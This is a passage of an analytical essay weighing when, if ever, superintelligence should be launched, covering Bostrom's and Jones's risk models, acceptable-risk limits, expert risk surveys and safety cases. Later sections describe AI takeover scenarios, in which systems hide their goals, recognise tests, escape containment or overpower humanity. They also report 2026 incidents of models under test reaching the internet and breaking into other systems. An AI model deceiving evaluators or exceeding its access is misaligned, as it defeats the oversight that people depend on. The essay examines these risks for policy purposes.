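| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting means caring less about a benefit the further away it is. At 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 years enjoyed now, while the 40 years people already expect are worth about 18. The gain is then less than twice what people stand to lose, instead of 35 times. So the 97% figure holds only for someone who cares as much about a year of life in the 2900s as about next year.

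The better life would be after a successful launch, the less time it is best to wait, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, waiting is still best whenever the risk is above about 34%, even if that life would be infinitely good. This is because a better life after launch makes it more important both to survive until the launch and for the launch to succeed.

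A large improvement in quality of life can also reverse the effect of discounting. With a starting risk of 50%, if life after launch is no better than today, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life would be twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

Risk aversion here means that each extra year of life is worth a little less than the one before. Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining lifespan. His main setting for risk aversion, taken from health economics research, is consistent with this, but it implies that people would accept the coin toss if winning gave them about 2.6 times as much life (after discounting). Many people would surely refuse that too, so the setting may understate how risk-averse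 people are about a gamble of this kind.

Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, before progress slows again. A starting risk of 50% would fall to 39% by the time AGI arrived, and a pause of 1.3 years would cut it to 20%, at which point launching is best. Bostrom's strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before launching, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If developers could skip the five slow years, they would do best to skip them and pause for the same 1.3 years, launching at a risk of 26%.

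This advice depends on a burst of safety progress that nobody has observed. If researchers learned little from the finished system, hurrying towards it would give up years of steady progress. A late pause also requires developers to hold back a system that is ready to use, and Bostrom lists many ways attempts to pause could backfire.

Another version of the model lets developers test a system whose true risk they don't know. They launch earlier if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. With AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. This supports the basic idea of the conditional case, since a rule that responds to evidence does better than a launch date chosen in advance.

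Finally, waiting does less harm if something else keeps people alive. If AGI is available today with a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If other treatments had already cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. Tool AI that slowed ageing would therefore provide some of the benefits of superintelligence and give people time to wait until superintelligence was safer.

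### Income is worth less risk than life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studied a similar gamble in which the main benefit is higher income. In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. In the model, people should keep using AI as long as another year of growth is worth more than the lives they put at risk.

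In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by how people trade money against danger. That is about six times average yearly consumption of $40,000. One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% and puts 1% of life's value at risk, so it is worth continuing until a year of life is worth ten times consumption. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them. How quickly this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks.

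If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. People would then use the AI for 40 years, until they were 55 times richer, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how good money can make life. People would stop after 4.5 years, when they were 57% richer, with a total risk of about 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with a γ of 1. Jones made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off, so the results mainly show how easily the answer changes with γ and the yearly risk.

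His second model has a single risk at launch and allows AI to extend life as well. These are the highest extinction risks worth accepting:

| What AI brings | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because there is a ceiling on how much wealth can improve people's lives. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years raises the acceptable risk much more. Most of that increase comes from the longer lives themselves, since halving the death rate would justify a risk of about 25% even if people got no richer. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units", because both are about how long people live.

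If Jones is right that γ is probably above 1, supporters of superintelligence can't justify much risk by promising abundance, at least to people who are already well off. To persuade them, supporters need to appeal to the medical benefits. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they might reasonably accept more risk. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones also warns that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person.

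Jones leaves safety research out of his models, though he notes that delay might be best if it lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extends the work to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, finds cases where pausing is best.

### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation is based on a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that count morally are those on people who exist or will exist anyway. He narrows this further by counting only people alive now. On the impersonal view, possible future lives also count, whoever lives them, so extinction is far worse because it also prevents every later generation.

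A simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021, which Bostrom cites, makes the difference easy to see. Binder considers the survival of humanity as a whole. Suppose humanity has a yearly chance λ of going extinct from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and a successful superintelligence would end those dangers. The chance that humanity survives if it launches after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*)(1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)). This is highest when humanity launches at a risk of

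*p* = λ/(λ + *r*).

This is almost the same as Bostrom's formula, with the extinction rate of the species in place of the death rate of individuals. But species die out much more slowly than people do. If λ is 0.1% a year and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the two approaches give very different answers:

| | People alive today | Survival of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss while waiting | 2.5% | 0.1% |
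| Risk at which to launch | 19% | 0.9% |
| Wait from 20% risk | 8 months | 29 years |
| Wait from 50% risk | 9.4 years | 38 years |

The impersonal view doesn't always call for such a long wait. If other dangers have a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the launch threshold rises to about 9%. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Getting through such a period quickly could be safer than staying in it longer.

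Bostrom himself made the classic impersonal argument for patience in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. If civilisation could spread through space and flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose about 1% of that future. Reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would gain about as much. On this view, a delay of a few decades is trivial, so safety matters far more than speed.

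The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the new paper's narrow focus on living people very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. He also has reservations about the older reasoning. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström warned a decade ago that politicians might take this kind of reasoning literally and use it to justify almost any sacrifice by people alive now.

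The astronomical argument also assumes that the future will eventually become safe. If humanity always faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, it would last another 1,000 years on average, and the billion-year future would almost certainly never happen. The argument is strongest if superintelligence or something else can bring that risk close to zero.

Caring about future generations can even support taking large risks, if the only alternative is never building the technology. Jones describes a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling the lifespan of every generation would double the total amount of life, so someone who cared equally about all generations would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction in exchange. But if people could get the same long lives after 30 years of safety work, taking that risk now would be much worse than waiting. The impersonal argument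 for caution therefore supports delaying superintelligence but gives no reason to give it up forever.

Critics argue that a purely person-affecting calculation gives absurd results when applied to the past. Suppose people in 1900 had been offered a gamble with a 4% chance of giving them 1,400 more years of life and a 96% chance of killing everyone. On Bostrom's simplest model, they should have taken it if they had the same 40 years left to live. Almost everyone alive today would then probably never have been born, and the calculation would have given that loss no weight.

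In a reply among the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the person-affecting view one possible "caucus in a 'moral parliament'", meaning one of several views that deserve a vote. Even a modest concern for later generations removes most of the case for accepting a high risk. Suppose all of humanity's future beyond the people now alive is worth as much as giving those people their 1,400 years. With a starting risk of 50%, and other dangers to humanity small enough to ignore, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 8%. If the future is worth ten times as much, the best wait is about 39 years and the risk at launch is below 1%.

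### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also stand for the share of people who would die in the launch. One critic applied this reading to the simple model and described a lottery that most people would find monstrous. It would certainly kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is 42 years, slightly more than the 40 people have now, so the lottery raises life expectancy by exactly as much as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

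The critic adds that the launch is even worse than the lottery for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the lottery's survivors could have children and rebuild, while a failed launch would leave nobody. So if the lottery is unacceptable, the launch should be too.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He also said that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good or bad. Although the lottery gives everyone the same chance, it leaves a few people with centuries of life and everyone else dead, which is bad if equality of outcomes matters.

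His point about life expectancy is correct, but it means that the 97% figure isn't enough to decide what anyone should do. The distinction between killing and allowing is less convincing, because a company that launches a system it expects to kill everyone is doing more than allowing deaths. The point about equality is better, because a shared gamble is fairer than a lottery that leaves a few winners, but it doesn't address the critic's worry about later generations.

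The critic also applied the argument to the timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under that model is when the risk is still 32%, which corresponds to a lottery that kills almost a third of humanity. In his own models, Jones also equates a 10% chance of extinction with the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people don't see the two as equal, and that taking their view seriously could lower the acceptable risk.

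### What people want

Häggström objects instead that Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what people want. He suggests asking ordinary people what chance of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects them to reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and to find the question absurd. He says that pushing ahead because people would supposedly benefit would be paternalism, and adds that Bostrom never mentions consent.

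The AI researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He notes that people want their children to have happy lives, don't want the world to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. A person might turn down centuries of extra life for any of these reasons without being confused about what is good for them.

Bostrom replies that people who worry about their children may want to wait, but people with dying parents may want to hurry. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He says the desire for the world not to end belongs in an analysis of extinction risk, which he left for later work. But this leaves out of his analysis the preference most likely to change the answer. Most people would presumably mind the end of humanity for reasons beyond their own deaths and those of their relatives.

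It is uncertain how much people would mind human extinction. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. The commenter also points to falling birth rates and how little people have sacrificed to prevent climate change. Others reply that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, which would make little sense if nobody cared about later generations. What people do with their money is also weak evidence of how much they care about extinction, since almost nobody can make a choice that would noticeably affect it.

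Häggström's prediction isn't a survey result, and people's first reactions to strange questions can be unreliable. Someone who refuses to consider a 1% risk today might think differently after a terminal cancer diagnosis. But the surgery analogy itself supports taking preferences seriously, since a patient can refuse an operation even if a doctor says it would raise their life expectancy. Bostrom accepts that the patient decides, and says his analysis is meant to inform such choices. It is helpful for that purpose, as long as nobody treats a longer expected life as proof that people would choose the gamble.

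### Outcomes worse than extinction

In Bostrom's models, people either die after a launch or live long lives of positive quality. This leaves out suffering risks, or s-risks, which Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor describe in their 2017 paper *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. These are risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. A superintelligence might, for example, run huge numbers of simulations containing minds that can suffer. Sotala and Gloor consider such outcomes comparable to extinction in both severity and probability.

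Even a small chance of a terrible life can change the result. Let *s* be the chance that a launch leaves everyone alive for 1,400 years in a condition so bad that each year cancels out *k* good ones. Launching now then beats never launching only if

(1 − *x* − *s*) × 1,400 − *s* × *k* × 1,400 > 40, or *x* + (1 + *k*)*s* < 97%.

If each terrible year cancels out ten good ones, a 5% chance of this outcome lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 97% to 42%. If it cancels out a hundred, a 1% chance is enough to rule out the launch. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of *s* or *k*. But they show that a model that leaves out suffering risks can be wrong by a wide margin.

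This also undermines Bostrom's claim that the acceptable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be higher than 97%, perhaps as high as 100%, because a misaligned system might not kill everyone. Survival is better than death only if the survivors' lives are worth living. People whom a superintelligence kept alive in permanent misery would be worse off than if it had killed them.

However, suffering risks aren't a decisive argument against ever building superintelligence. Sotala and Gloor point out that a well-designed system could also prevent vast suffering, including suffering that people might cause with other technologies. Humans and animals already suffer a great deal, and delay prolongs that suffering. But suffering risks should change how developers think about safety. A system that is almost aligned might keep people alive without caring whether they suffer, so reducing the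 chance of extinction doesn't automatically reduce the chance of something worse.

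## How much risk is acceptable, and how anyone could show it is that low

Bostrom and Jones could calculate the best choice because they assumed a probability of catastrophe. Nobody knows the real probability, so a promise to manage the risk carefully means little by itself. Someone has to set a limit on the risk, someone has to show that a system falls below it, and someone has to be able to stop the launch if it doesn't. A limit of 1 in a million is useless if no test can distinguish that risk from 1 in 10, or if developers can ignore the result.

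### Setting a limit

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström imagines sitting in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. This would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision about GPT-5, which it had not yet released. He thinks OpenAI should be even more careful than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of disaster in the AI case, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

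The stakes are less one-sided than the taxi comparison suggests, because the possible benefits are far greater than saving five minutes. The taxi is a good comparison for releasing one more commercial product, but Bostrom's heart patient is closer to the case of a superintelligence that might cure most diseases.

Häggström's precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and thought this very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead anyway. In 2023, OpenAI similarly concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, said that more research was needed, and released it. The physicists were arguably in a better position, since they could calculate the danger from known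 physics, while nobody has a comparable theory of what a new AI system will do.

The acceptable level of risk can't be zero. Häggström says a risk of 10⁻³⁰ wouldn't bother him, since crossing a street is more dangerous. In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023, Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He doesn't give a number for his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%.

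With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in a million risk that everyone dies amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and a 2% risk amounts to 160 million. Häggström doesn't treat these sums as decisive, because multiplying very small probabilities by enormous harms can give absurd results. If the harm includes everyone who might ever live, some estimates of their number make the expected loss enormous even at a risk of 10⁻³⁰, which would rule out everyday acts such as crossing a street. This is a good reason to distrust the arithmetic for extremely small risks, but it doesn't help defend a risk of 2%, which is about the chance of drawing one particular card from a pack.

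A limit also has to state what it covers. If each release of a new model carries a risk *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. With several companies each releasing several models a year, that wouldn't take long. If 2% were the limit for all 35 releases together, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

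The formula treats the risk from each release as independent. The total risk would be lower if all the releases depended on the same unknown, such as whether a particular training method produces safe goals, because surviving ten releases would then be good evidence that the eleventh would be safe. But each new model is more capable than the last, so the earlier ones may have been safe only because they were weak.

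Other dangerous industries have much stricter limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives these examples:

| Industry | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | "Broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant per year |

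The nuclear limits are easier to apply to superintelligence. If a launch catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. A 2% risk in the year of launch would therefore be 200 times the level that British regulators call unacceptable, even before considering how many people would die together. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains that risk analysts measure this separately as "societal risk", the chance of an event with many deaths.

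Aaronson would object that strict limits can also do harm. He argues that campaigners against nuclear power made it so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel, which contributed to climate change. Superintelligence might also be the only way to get a cure for ageing, whereas electricity can be generated without nuclear power. These are good reasons to allow superintelligence more risk than a power station. But loosening the British limit a hundredfold would still allow only a 1% risk in the year of launch.

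AI companies rarely state a limit of this kind. Most use capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can help someone make a biological weapon. These thresholds determine when a company adds safeguards, but they don't set how likely a disaster is allowed to be once the safeguards are in place.

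Many companies also judge marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds compared with a baseline such as human experts, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can let the total danger rise without anyone noticing. If companies allow each model to be 10% riskier than the one before it, the 25th successor can be more than ten times as risky as the original without any company breaking its rule.

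### What experts think the risk is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known estimates of the risk. In 2023 they invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

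Only 15% of those invited replied, and researchers alarmed about AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, responds in its *FAQ* that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Different wordings of the question also gave medians of 5% or 10%. The most convincing response is that people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. This makes it unlikely that committed campaigners produced the result, but it also means that many of the answers came from people who had hardly considered the question.

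Other groups give very different numbers:

| Group or person | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% (median) |
| Experts on global risks, 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% (median) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or disempowerment by AI | 40–60% (median) |
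| Geoffrey Hinton | AI catastrophe | 10–20% |
| Elon Musk | AI catastrophe | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei | AI catastrophe | 10–25% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within a decade | Above 10% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, safety researcher | AI catastrophe | 99.99% |

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the forecasting tournament that produced the 2022 figures. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the figure from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Hubinger's estimate, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives the other individual estimates. The Axios article also quotes Hinton's remark that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess", and reports AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view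 that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as doom, since people use the word to mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a clearer test, the death of more than 10% of the world's population. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. The Harvard audience got almost the same question as Grace's researchers, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that the audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger. The audience also answered more than two years after the researchers, when AI had become much more capable.

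*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least worried. The survey can't show whether learning about the arguments makes people worry or whether worried people are more likely to learn about them.

Even people who have thought hard about the subject still disagree widely about the size of the risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and experts chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

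Spread evenly over about 75 years, a 20% risk is roughly 0.3% a year, or 30 times the British "unacceptable" level for nuclear plants. The sceptics' 0.12% is about 1 in 60,000 a year, which is below that level but still well above "broadly acceptable". But the danger would probably be concentrated in the years around a launch. Someone who trusts both groups equally should use the average, which is about 10% and comes almost entirely from the higher estimate. For their weighted average to fall below 1%, they would have to be more than 95% sure the sceptics are right.

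These numbers are too unreliable to show that the risk is 5% rather than 1% or 20%. But a developer who wants to launch needs good evidence that the risk is low, and such wide disagreement among informed people means nobody has that evidence yet.

### Whether present methods could meet any limit

The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the risk is close to 100%. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, divide the argument into four claims:

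1. Current techniques can produce superintelligence, because more computing power and data keep making systems more capable and nothing blocks the way.
2. Its goals would not include human survival. Developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can neither specify a system's goals exactly nor inspect them afterwards. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and a system that is merely indifferent to people could kill them as a side effect.
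3. Such a system could escape containment and overpower humanity.
4. The first failure would be the last. The system would hide its goals until people could no longer stop it, and nobody can learn from an extinction.

The conclusion holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of disaster at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. At 50% each, the chance is about 6%, and at 10% each, it is 1 in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that a person can doubt every step of the argument and still find the risk far too high.

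*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) supports the second claim with simple mathematical models. In one example, a restaurant's goal is to serve many meals and keep its customers satisfied. A system maximising a score that rises with both can still sacrifice satisfaction completely if serving as many meals as possible earns the highest score. In the models, catastrophic outcomes remain possible even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about alignment. The models show how a nearly correct goal can go badly wrong, but not how often real training would produce such a goal.

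Critics have questioned whether bad goals would lead to disaster. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that "misaligned" usually means only that a system has some goal people didn't want. A system that flatters its users could be misaligned in this sense. The argument for disaster requires a system that cares far too little about whether humans lose power, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own evidence.

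*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence would probably be misaligned and far stronger than people, but denies that this guarantees catastrophe. People might still be able to punish it, or it might have to compete with rival systems for what people produce. Even without rivals, it might have a long-term interest in keeping people productive. This is an objection to the claim that everyone would certainly die, but it gives little reason to expect that people would live well afterwards. The argument also depends on people producing something the system couldn't make more cheaply itself.

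Aaronson replies differently in *AI safety*, another blog post, where he suggests that people would notice a slightly dangerous AI before anyone built a very dangerous one. The argument for an urgent pause therefore depends on a "sharp turn", in which one generation of models is suddenly able to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable system would hide the warning signs. Hiding them takes skill, though, and early systems would probably be bad at it, so warnings seem likely. They help only if developers stop when they see them.

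These replies make the book's near-certainty hard to accept. They don't show that the risk is below 1%, which is what a developer would have to show. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to current techniques, so even if they are right, a better method could change the answer.

### Turning tests into evidence of safety

Engineers often write a safety case for a dangerous system, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with one main claim, for example, that a factory robot has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone in a year. The engineers break this into smaller claims, support each with tests, theory or experience, and then look for anything that would undermine a step in the argument.

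A safety case can look rigorous without anyone understanding it. Barrett and colleagues worked through one for a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that operate near people. In their example, the decision-maker also lists what they don't understand, including where the main claim's figure of 1 in 10,000 came from. The decision-maker must then learn the answer, have good reason to rely on someone who knows it, or postpone the decision.

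The easiest safety case for an AI system is that it is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Companies gather evidence for this by testing their models for dangerous abilities. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act independently. OpenAI rated each from low to critical, and the worst rating determined what the company could do with the model. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. This argument can't work for superintelligence, which would have all of these abilities by definition. Its developers would instead have to show that it wouldn't try to cause harm, or that people could stop it.

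Häggström argues that testing may fail to show this, partly because no finite set of tests can cover every situation a system will meet. Users, for example, kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 months after its release. Even for ordinary random failures, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in a million, and they can't run even one trial of a takeover.

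Second, a system might recognise a test and behave well only for as long as it lasts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new system is dangerous. A safe system always passes the test, and a dangerous one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is

0.1*q* / (0.1*q* + 0.9).

If the test catches 90% of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 1.1%. If dangerous systems can usually recognise the test, so that it catches only 10% of them, a pass lowers the risk only to about 9.1%. Passing six tests that each catch 90% of dangerous systems would bring the risk below 1 in a million if their chances of catching a dangerous system were independent. But a system that can recognise one test can probably recognise the others.

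Third, testing can be dangerous, because people have to run a system before they know whether it is safe. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' systems, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. A superintelligence might also manipulate the people testing it.

Testing is still useful despite these problems. Failing a test is strong evidence that a system is dangerous, and researchers can look for deception by studying a model's internal workings or by observing it when it has no reason to suspect a test. But the better a system is at deceiving people, the less evidence a passed test provides that it is safe.

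### What companies did in 2026

Outside evaluators gained much better access in 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to what its own employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR and three other groups in November.

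OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

No one outside the companies can yet stop a launch. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume, and Anthropic's later delay to a training run was also voluntary. METR can only publish what it finds, whereas bank examiners report to a regulator that can close a bank. Senator Sanders's bill would give a new federal agency the power to stop development, but Congress has not passed it.

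### Scientific consensus as a standard

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep superintelligence banned until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably. This may sound vaguer than a number, but there is a good reason for it. Barrett and colleagues distinguish four situations:

- People can test the system directly and thoroughly.
- The system exists, but nobody can test it in every situation.
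- The system doesn't exist yet, but it is of a familiar kind, such as a new design of aircraft.
- The system is unlike anything before it.

Regulators often approve familiar kinds of systems before anyone has built them, relying on similar systems and well-established theory. Superintelligence is unlike anything before it, so people can't use experience to check either a conclusion about its risk or the argument for that conclusion. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people can then judge only the quality of the reasoning and of the process that led experts to agree, which is much like relying on scientific consensus.

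It is unclear whose agreement would count as a consensus that a system is safe. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but many have barely thought about extinction. Safety researchers have thought about it most, but many chose their field because they were already worried. Company scientists have the best information, but also a financial interest in the answer. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives weight to the 2023 statement on extinction risk partly because many of the experts who signed it are independent of the industry. It would be sensible to consider independence when judging a consensus on safety too. A panel could include all of these groups, as long as people with a stake in the launch were not a majority.

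Even if a large majority of experts agree that a system is safe, that might not be enough. Suppose 90% of experts put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% put it at 50%. The average estimate is still about 5%. The condition should therefore apply to the level of risk, and the panel should have to explain why the worried minority is wrong.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) compares the problem with climate change. In the early twentieth century, leading scientists disagreed about whether carbon dioxide would warm the planet because they believed different simple models. Good models appeared in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus followed in the 1980s and 1990s, after much more observation. Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models. It may stay there longer than climate science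 did, since nobody can observe a superintelligence before someone builds one, or predict in detail what a much more intelligent system would do.

There may never be a consensus that superintelligence in general is safe, but a consensus about one particular design is easier to imagine. Researchers might develop a training method with a well-tested theory behind it, use it on a series of gradually stronger systems, and find that each behaves as the theory predicts. A superintelligence trained the same way would then be closer to a familiar kind of system. This would take time, and Ziosi and colleagues blame the speed of AI progress for the present lack of any stable consensus. If the methods change every few months, any consensus scientists reach will apply to the previous generation of systems.

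As long as experts disagree about the risk, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström says that developers must show in advance that the risk is small. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. The paper argues that this is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges governments to regulate the extinction risk from AI. But the paper acknowledges that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content, and a duty to regulate would not necessarily require a ban.

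In 2023, Aaronson put the burden of proof on those who would restrict AI. He compared AI to an alien that had landed on Earth but had not drawn a weapon, and said that we should "hold our fire" until we learned more. He also asked what right anyone had to take away a technology that the world had already seen. That was reasonable for the chatbots of the time, which had done little harm and which companies could switch off, but it is much less reasonable for a system that might be impossible to switch off. Delay also does irreversible harm, because people die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. But society can end a delay when the evidence improves, and it cannot undo extinction. Developers also have most of the evidence, so it makes sense to ask them to produce it.

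### Danger from systems that obey

Even a consensus that developers can control superintelligence would not cover all of the risk. Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power such a system gives to whoever uses it, which remains even if the system is perfectly aligned. He imagines a doomsday cult member asking for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and evades vaccines. A well-made system would refuse, but armed forces and open-source developers might want systems with fewer restrictions. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that removing such safeguards from one open model cost only a few hundred dollars.

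Some people do want to cause mass death. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s and had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill millions. Its attacks killed dozens of people, partly because its members weren't competent enough to do worse. Superintelligent AI could give such groups the skills they lack. If a billion people used these systems and one in 10 million of them wanted to cause mass death, there would be 100 attempts. Safeguards that stopped 99% of them would still let one through on average.

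Nielsen says that alignment research may increase the danger. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite, but it also made ChatGPT a hugely successful product and helped start the present race. He fears that better alignment will similarly bring superintelligence sooner, before governments can cope with the weapons it makes possible. His warning is fair for research that mainly makes products more attractive, but less alignment wouldn't necessarily make people safer, since they would then face uncontrolled systems as well as dangerous users.

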